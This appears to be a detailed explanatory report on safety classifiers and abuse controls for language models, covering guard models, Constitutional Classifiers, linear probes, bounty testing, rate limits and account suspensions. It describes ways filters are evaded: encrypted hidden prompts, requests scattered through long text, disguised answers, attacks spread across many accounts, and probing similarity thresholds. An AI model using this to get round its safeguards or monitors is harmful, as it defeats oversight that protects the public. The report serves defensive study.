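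Training the guard on three wordings of each harmful request almost eliminated the misses and also helped with new types of attack. But the training data contained indirect language only in harmful examples, so the guard started to flag indirect language in general. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of those false alarms but slightly lowered recall.

The last row shows the risk of a common remedy for over-refusal, training on safe prompts that look dangerous. Adding the OR-Bench prompts barely reduced false alarms on XSTest and eliminated the improvement on other sets of harmful prompts. Recall on requests that used persuasion fell from 36% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts are indirect and touch on sensitive subjects, as many persuasive attacks do, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe.

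Karne got a better compromise by training on harmless requests that contained alarming words, written at all three levels of explicitness, and by penalizing changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text. This version flagged 4.8% of the XSTest prompts and kept recall at 88%, but it caught fewer persuasive attacks than the version without these additions. His results suggest that each style of wording should appear in both harmful and harmless training examples. They also show that a developer has to retest for both types of error after every addition. All of his requests were single messages in English, so his results don't show how well the method works in other languages.

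### Checking the reply as well as the request

Rewording a request changes the user's message but may leave a harmful answer much the same. In *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) compared checks on the user's message with checks on the model's answer. Their system looks for attempts to use an AI agent to manipulate someone in a personal relationship, for example to extract money from a lonely person.

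The check before generation reads all the user's messages so far, without the assistant's replies. If it finds too much risk, it refuses and the main model never runs. The check after generation reads the model's new reply in the context of the conversation and replaces a harmful reply with a refusal. Both checks use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with the same scoring rules. The researchers ran the second check on finished transcripts, not in a live conversation.

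They tested the system on 1,000 five-turn conversations, half from users seeking to manipulate someone and half from possible victims seeking advice. In half of each group, they had rewritten the user's messages in more indirect language. With only the first check in place, rewording raised the share of all conversations with harmful help from 0.0% to 4.6% for one small model, Llama 3.2, and from 0.0% to 5.8% for another, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With the check after generation, the share stayed at 0.0% for both. These figures include the possible victims' conversations, so the rates among manipulators alone, shown below, are higher.

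| Main model | Check before generation: direct wording | Reworded | Check after generation: direct wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The check before generation still prevented most of the harm, since without any check the two smaller models helped more than 70% of the manipulators. But with only that check in place, all four models gave more harmful help after the rewording. The check after generation had more information, because the model's reply turned a vague request into specific messages and plans.

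Neither check was dependable on its own. In the wider experiment across eight models, the first check failed almost completely with one Llama model, and the second did so with a larger Qwen model. With both checks in place, the judge found no harmful help in any of the 4,000 manipulators' conversations.

That result may overstate the system's benefit because GPT-4o-mini also judged the final conversations. The checks still reduced harmful help when two other models did the judging, but a third, a small Llama model, rated the protected conversations as more harmful. Human annotators and GPT-4o-mini also rarely agreed on which replies were harmful.

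The system also knew in advance which users were victims and did not check their conversations. When the researchers removed this information, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' conversations with one model and 5.2% with another. A list of alarming words would not measure this kind of over-refusal, because a person asking how to recognise manipulation describes much the same behaviour as a person planning it.

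### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, a filter with much less computing time than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt, however good its training data.

The proof rests on several assumptions. The filter's developer can send test prompts to the main model but cannot use its internal workings when the filter is in service. The filter must let through nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything, and there must be a large variety of innocent prompts. Finally, there must be time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but which take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

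One such puzzle starts with a number *r* and a number *n* that is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. The task is to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step. Anyone who knows the primes can instead divide 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), call the remainder *e*, and calculate *r*^*e*. For example, if *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. With the shortcut, 1,024 divided by 20 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is 16. When the primes are enormous and *t* is very large, only the puzzle's creator can get the answer quickly.

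In the proof, an attacker uses the answer to such a puzzle as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random digits. Language models normally use random digits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can have a model write an innocent-looking prompt using the encrypted digits instead. The main model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

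Ball and colleagues' theorem is that such a model can exist, and they acknowledge that the one they construct is contrived, since an ordinary chatbot has no routine for recovering hidden digits from its users' sentences. The result therefore doesn't set a minimum error rate for Llama Guard or any other product, and it doesn't prevent a filter from stopping most attacks that people actually use. The researchers reply that weaknesses in computer security have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and they cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that stole over $60 million. A milder form of the same imbalance is already familiar, since a large model may understand a language or a coded phrase that its small guard does not.

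The theorem would not apply if the provider made the filter as powerful as the main model, but then each check would take about as much computation as an answer, and the provider would need a reason to trust the filter more than the model. The provider could also avoid the theorem by giving the filter access to the main model's internal workings. Karne tested three such monitors that need little computation. They let through 259 to 270 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softened, more than any of the text guards except Llama Guard 3. Access alone is therefore not enough, because the main model's internal signs of harm also weaken when the wording softens.

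Another option is to check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, but it applies only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

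## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025 to 2026

Llama Guard and its successors each cover many kinds of harm. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers more narrowly, to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It published one version in January 2025 and another that needs much less compute in January 2026.

### The first system

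In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most prohibited questions in a domain. They reasoned that a person without scientific training would need help with many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A universal jailbreak could help such a person with every step, whereas a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use.

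The system starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the prohibited list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifiers tend to treat the whole subject as dangerous. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the lists, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

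Anthropic trained a language model to be helpful but not to refuse, and used it to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. Software then produced more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting the existing ones in the style of known jailbreaks, and a third model invented new attacks. The researchers transformed harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which gave the classifiers less reason to treat an unusual style as a sign of harm. Karne found that other guards relied on this shortcut. The researchers also added harmless requests written by contractors.

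Two classifiers learn from this data. The input classifier reads the request before Claude answers. It looks for prohibited requests, and it also blocks attempts to agree on a code or to get an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the request. It needs to block these attempts because the output classifier sees only the answer.

The output classifier works while Claude is still writing. After each token, it estimates the chance that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Since the system can't take back a decision to stop, what counts in practice is the highest estimate so far. If three tokens get estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the highest so far runs 0.1, 0.7, 0.7. Training on the highest estimate alone is unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues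 therefore trained it on a mixture:

prediction = (1 − *ω*) × current estimate + *ω* × highest estimate so far

They started with *ω* at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Halfway through that rise, the prediction at the third token in the example would be 0.45.

### Testing the prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype through the bug bounty company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and gave them ten prohibited questions. Anyone who found a single strategy that got Claude to answer all ten could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

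The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No report had passing answers to all ten questions, although nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had passing answers to more than five. The most successful participant answered six across all of their reports.

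Sharma and colleagues used that best performance to illustrate why partial success may not be enough. In a simplified version of their calculation, someone has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The real chance would probably be higher, because people can retry and fill gaps from textbooks.

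However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the test showed only that a very strict filter is hard to get past. The grading was also imperfect. Some of the best-scoring reports contained questions so vague, or answers so long, that Sharma and colleagues doubted the answers would help anyone. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

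The researchers also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With only Claude's trained refusals, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the benefit came from the input classifier, at least for attacks designed against the complete system.

### The practical version and its 0.38%

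Anthropic made a version it could deploy by building the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanding the list of permitted content and resetting the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude.

It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points over Claude without the classifiers, measured on 5,000 conversations. That amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant, according to Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Later accounts have sometimes misreported the figure as the share of all traffic refused. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Wider coverage also blocked more harmless requests. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the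 same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

Anthropic opened the chemical-weapons version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged participants to get the model to answer eight questions. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours. Four participants succeeded on all eight, all of them in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline one that had to be changed from question to question and needed parts of an answer supplied in advance. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

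In some ways, the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could retrain them and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. But a real attacker could keep trying for much longer than a week.

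### Why Anthropic replaced it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. An attacker could scatter a request through a long harmless text and have Claude piece it together, so the input classifier, which checked only the prompt, found nothing prohibited. An attacker could also have Claude disguise its answer, so the output classifier, which checked only the answer, did not detect the harm.

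Such methods make the model's answers less accurate, because a model that has to decode a request and disguise its answer has less capacity left for the problem. The researchers measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. That range worried the researchers, who expected attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

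### Reading the answer together with the request

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It first judges the request alone, as an input classifier does. If the request passes, it checks the answer in small batches of tokens as Claude writes. A disguised answer is easier to recognise when the classifier can also read the instructions for disguising it, and a scattered request often becomes recognisable when Claude starts to put the pieces together.

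The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, on the answer as well as the prompt. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

In a new round of bounty testing, Anthropic counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which it defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 in the old system over 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

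### What a cascade costs

To reduce computation, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange, referring suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage requires some extra computation but does not affect the user, so the first stage can flag far more traffic than a classifier that refuses directly. OpenAI's biology safeguards use a similar arrangement, although their first stage only identifies the topic.

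The system stops an attack only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flagged 98% of attacks and the second flagged 95% of those, it would stop 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

Their first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it referred about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1, the average cost per exchange is:

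1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

So the cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 33 of those 43 percentage points, or 77% of the total. Halving the referrals would reduce the total only to 38%, while a first stage that used no compute would reduce it to 10%.

The complete cascade cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. Part of the saving came from the second stage's newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and more efficient software, rather than from having two stages. The new model and software by themselves cut the cost to a third.

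### Linear probes

A nearly free first stage is possible because Claude has already done most of the work. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next word. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

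*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*s are the activations, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. A function called the sigmoid then turns the score *z* into a probability of harm:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

If a probe reads two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. A real probe may use hundreds of thousands of activations, but Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

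A probe that judged each token separately would raise many false alarms, because one odd word could produce a very high score. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens (a sliding-window mean). Suppose 15 harmless tokens score −3 and the next scores 9. The last token alone has a probability of harm of over 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −2.25, which corresponds to about 10%. The average rises above zero only if high scores persist or are extreme. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since this requires storing only one number.

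Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words and end differently, one in a recipe for a poison and one in advice on storing chemicals. A probe trained equally on every token would learn to give the shared beginning a 50% chance of harm. To avoid this, the researchers gave each position *t* in the text a weight that depends on its averaged score:

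weight of position *t* = *e*^(score at *t*) / (sum of *e*^(score) over all positions)

If one position scores −3 and another scores 2, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for giving low scores to the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one wrong flag is enough to stop an answer. In tests, the probe performed best with both the averaging and the weighting.

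Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the two classifiers from the cascade, using about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, better than the cascade's first stage and almost as good as its second, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

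Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. By contrast, the monitors in each of Karne's pairs mostly missed the same requests, and his monitors that read activations did poorly with softened wording. Among other differences between the tests, Anthropic trained its probe on many kinds of disguised attacks in one domain, while Karne's requests covered many subjects and used ordinary indirect language. Probes may therefore work well only on the styles of attack in their training data.

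### The system of January 2026

The final design runs a probe on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Since the probe itself uses almost no computation, the system needs about 5.5% of the computation required to run the classifier on all traffic, one eighth of the earlier cascade's 43%. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

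Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores real messages without acting on the scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Cost is relative to the separate classifiers. A universal jailbreak here is an attack that got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on all eight questions.

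| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

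The design easily explains the large fall in computation, but the gain in security is less certain. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. If they were no better, chance would produce a gap at least that favourable a little under 5% of the time. They are probably harder to break, but the counts are too small to rank the three among themselves. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final system is only weak evidence of improvement, because at the old system's rate of four in 695,000 queries, there would have been about a one in three chance of finding none in 198,000.

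Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems. It raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have helped them. But it replaced half of the questions and paid less for attacks that worked on only some of them, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% flag rate as an 87% drop in refusals from the first system. But the first system's 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a different set of conversations. In the paper's comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests the system correctly stopped. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many, so readers can't calculate the system's precision.

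### Stricter classifiers for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic applied classifiers much more broadly with its new model, Claude Fable 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company kept the blocking classifiers for chemistry and biology that it uses on all its recent leading models, and added new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When a new classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

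Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its thresholds to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only the harmless requests in this margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than for any earlier model and accepted that it would block more legitimate work.

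Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In response, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and it considered the bypass a minor one that had reached only borderline material. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

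Later updates indicate how many legitimate requests the margin had caught. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1 in September. Part of that reduction came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now allowed people to use the model to find flaws, though not to develop ways of exploiting them, so some requests that had counted as prohibited or doubtful became permitted.

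### Bounty testing as evidence

Anthropic has relied heavily on bounties to judge these classifiers. ITPro quotes the company as saying that a bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's staff also tested the model, for thousands of hours in total, before access was suspended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but that someone probably would eventually.

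Paying people to break a system tests it much harder than running a fixed set of prompts does, because people adapt to what they find. But the result depends on what the organiser pays for. When the public challenge opened, Simon Willison objected on his weblog to the goal of the first bounty, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks applies to novices who need help with every step, but an expert stuck on one step might need only one answer.

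After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. It is developing a draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A narrow jailbreak could still rank as serious if it let an expert do something that existing tools can't.

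Bounties also test a system only against the people who choose to enter. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The table's zero for that system therefore means only that bounty participants found none. They presented their work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat a paper's experiments. All four rounds of testing were Anthropic's own and covered one domain.

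The clearest independent result comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5. AISI scored answers to biological misuse questions by the specific technical details they contained. Against Anthropic's system, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with better prompting. AISI does not say which generation of the classifiers it attacked. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

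AISI notes that the attack took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with fewer resources. Both companies have since added defences against this attack.

The attack on Anthropic's system cost only about $330 and used about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as all the bounty participants together sent to the final system. AISI ran it from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and says an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flags. Because the method can adapt to an improved classifier, AISI recommends monitoring traffic for suspicious patterns across many requests, which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect.

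## Rate limits and suspensions: repeated attempts and many accounts

AISI could send 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system only because Anthropic had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. Rate limits and suspensions normally restrict repeated attempts, but both depend on the provider knowing which messages come from the same person.

### The token bucket

Many online services enforce rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. Tokens here are permits to send requests, not word fragments, so "credits" is a clearer name. Each account has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of credits and refills at a steady rate. Every request uses one credit, and the server rejects requests while the bucket is empty.

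Suppose the bucket holds 60 credits and gains one per second. Someone who has been idle can send 60 requests at once, but after that only one per second. If they pause for 20 seconds, they can send another 20 together. The server stores only the time of the last update and the number of credits left, and recalculates when a new request arrives:

credits now = the smaller of 60 and (credits left + seconds since the last update × 1)

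In any period, a user can send at most the bucket's capacity plus the credits added during that period, which comes to 120 requests in the first minute. A simpler counter that restarts every minute with a limit of 60 allows the same 120 requests within a second or two, if 60 arrive just before the restart and 60 just after.

Some requests need far more computation than others, so instead of counting requests, a provider can limit the number of tokens (word fragments) processed or the estimated computation used. It doesn't know how long an answer will be, but it can reserve enough of the user's allowance for the longest answer permitted and then return what wasn't used. It can also set a separate, much smaller allowance for flagged messages.

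The provider must also decide whose requests to count together.

| Limit applies to | How someone avoids it | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens another account | People who share the account |
| Key for software access | Gets another key | Every customer of a business that uses one key |
| Payment method | Uses another card | Relatives or colleagues who share the card |
| Network address | Connects from elsewhere | Everyone in the same office or university |

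A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models may send all its customers' messages with one API key. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises these businesses to attach a safety identifier, a code for each customer, to every request. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one customer instead of blaming the whole business.

### Capacity and misuse

Capacity limits count requests, word fragments or cost, and a provider can reasonably raise them for customers who pay more. They do little against jailbreaks, because a harmful answer takes no more computation than a harmless one. Under the bucket limit described above, a person could make 1,000 attempts in under 16 minutes.

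Paying more should not raise a limit on flagged attempts, which can be very low, since most people rarely trigger a flag.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of evading the classifier. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
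| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

If the provider suspends an account at its third flag, the attacker has a 0.3% chance of success with that account. An attacker who can open new accounts gets three more attempts with each, and needs about 231 accounts for a 50% chance of success. AISI's attack used 660,000 queries. If one in ten had raised a flag, the same limit would have required 22,000 accounts.

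In practice, attempts affect one another and differ in their chance of success. A classifier will usually give the same message the same score, so repeating a message exactly achieves almost nothing. Attackers also differ in skill. If one in ten had a 1% chance per attempt and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.1%, but only about 10% of attackers would have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, not 63%. But attackers also learn from their failures. If each failure raised the chance of success by 1% of its current value (from 0.1% to 0.101%, and so on), an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 208 attempts, which would require only 70 accounts. A method that has worked once will probably also work on the next question, so the attacker may not have to search again.

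A limit of three flags can also suspend honest users. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has an 8% chance of collecting three flags if the errors fall at random. A toxicologist whose harmless messages are flagged 1% of the time is almost certain to collect three over the same number of messages. If the provider counted only flags from the past day, and the first user spread those messages evenly over ten days, the risk of suspension would drop to about 0.15%. But an attacker who made two attempts a day would never be suspended, and would have an even chance of succeeding within 347 days with a single account.

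### OpenAI's suspensions over child sexual abuse material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures to interrupt people who seek child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT and direct them to help. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which is based on OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT ends the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from the user's history. In some cases OpenAI also suspends the account and emails the user the reason for the suspension and its length. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that OpenAI may report repeat offenders to the authorities.

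Press accounts differ on how long the first suspension lasts. Newsroom America says it lasts 24 hours, as does Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. According to Business Today, OpenAI has not specified a standard 24-hour period. On its general help page about suspensions, OpenAI says only that they last "for a period of time". These accounts are compatible if 24 hours is the usual length and OpenAI reserves the right to vary it.

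The new measures cover personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps. They don't yet cover business, school or healthcare workspaces, voice mode, the desktop apps or the programming tool Codex. People who use ChatGPT without signing in may see the warning, but they have no account for OpenAI to suspend. OpenAI's rules already prohibited these requests, and its models should still refuse them where the new measures don't apply.

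A one-day suspension alone would do little to stop repeated attempts. Someone who made one attempt a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 31% chance of succeeding within a year. The longer suspensions and closures would prevent this. The first suspension seems designed more to make people stop and seek help, and OpenAI developed it with advice from the child-protection organisations Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. It is too early to know whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

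The suspension is also milder than a policy OpenAI had described earlier. Under that policy, OpenAI reported every upload of such material and every request for it to a US clearing house, and immediately banned the account. It is unclear how the two policies relate.

Users can appeal, but appealing does not restore access, and a one-day suspension may end before anyone decides the appeal. Delays are more serious when an account stays closed. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, a computer science student describes losing access to experiment notes and discussions of papers after what the student believed was a technical error. The student reported sending emails for several days without getting a reply.

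### Thousands of accounts for distillation

Suspensions deter users only if losing an account matters to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes customers who had little to lose from a suspension. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

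| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, programming and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming and use of tools |

That is an average of almost 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a few weeks. A volume limit would have had to be very strict to matter. A cap of 100 exchanges per account would have forced the companies to use more than 160,000 accounts, but it would also have cut off many of Anthropic's ordinary customers. A limit on flagged attempts would not have helped either, because a typical request was harmless in itself. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst.

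Bans had little effect because the companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell it through large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, the service replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, so the traffic from each account looked more varied.

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and their requests had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Network addresses and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a message, helped Anthropic identify who was responsible. Some of Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected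 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Any one of these signals can have an innocent explanation, so a provider needs to combine them. Suppose that one pair of accounts in 1,000 belongs to the same fraudulent network, and that pairs from a network are 500 times as likely as other pairs to share a payment method. A shared payment method then raises the chance of a connection from 0.1% to about 33%. If matching timing is 20 times as likely within a network, it raises the chance further, to about 91%. This calculation assumes the two signals are independent, but colleagues who share a company card also tend to work the same hours, so multiplying the figures for them would overstate the chance of a fraudulent connection.

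Anthropic has not published the underlying data, and in the same post it uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. OpenAI, a competitor with similar interests, has provided some support for them. According to Just Security, it told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

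### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Anthropic also looked for variations on the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already proposed searching for near-duplicates to protect image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). An attacker who can see only a classifier's answers may send it thousands of slightly different versions of a picture to find a small change that makes it misidentify the object. A long run of such similar pictures is unusual, even though each one looks harmless.

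Their defence converts each picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It then measures the average distance between a new query and the most similar of the user's earlier queries. If that distance is below a threshold, the provider treats the sequence as an attack and can close the account. An attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts leaves fewer near-duplicates in each history. The provider can counter this by searching all accounts together, but it must then store and compare far more data.

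Feng and colleagues showed how to evade such defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). When a defence rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones, an attacker can use the rejections to estimate its similarity threshold. Their method does this first, then chooses queries that differ just enough to pass but still advance the attack. Against several recent defences, it raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100%.

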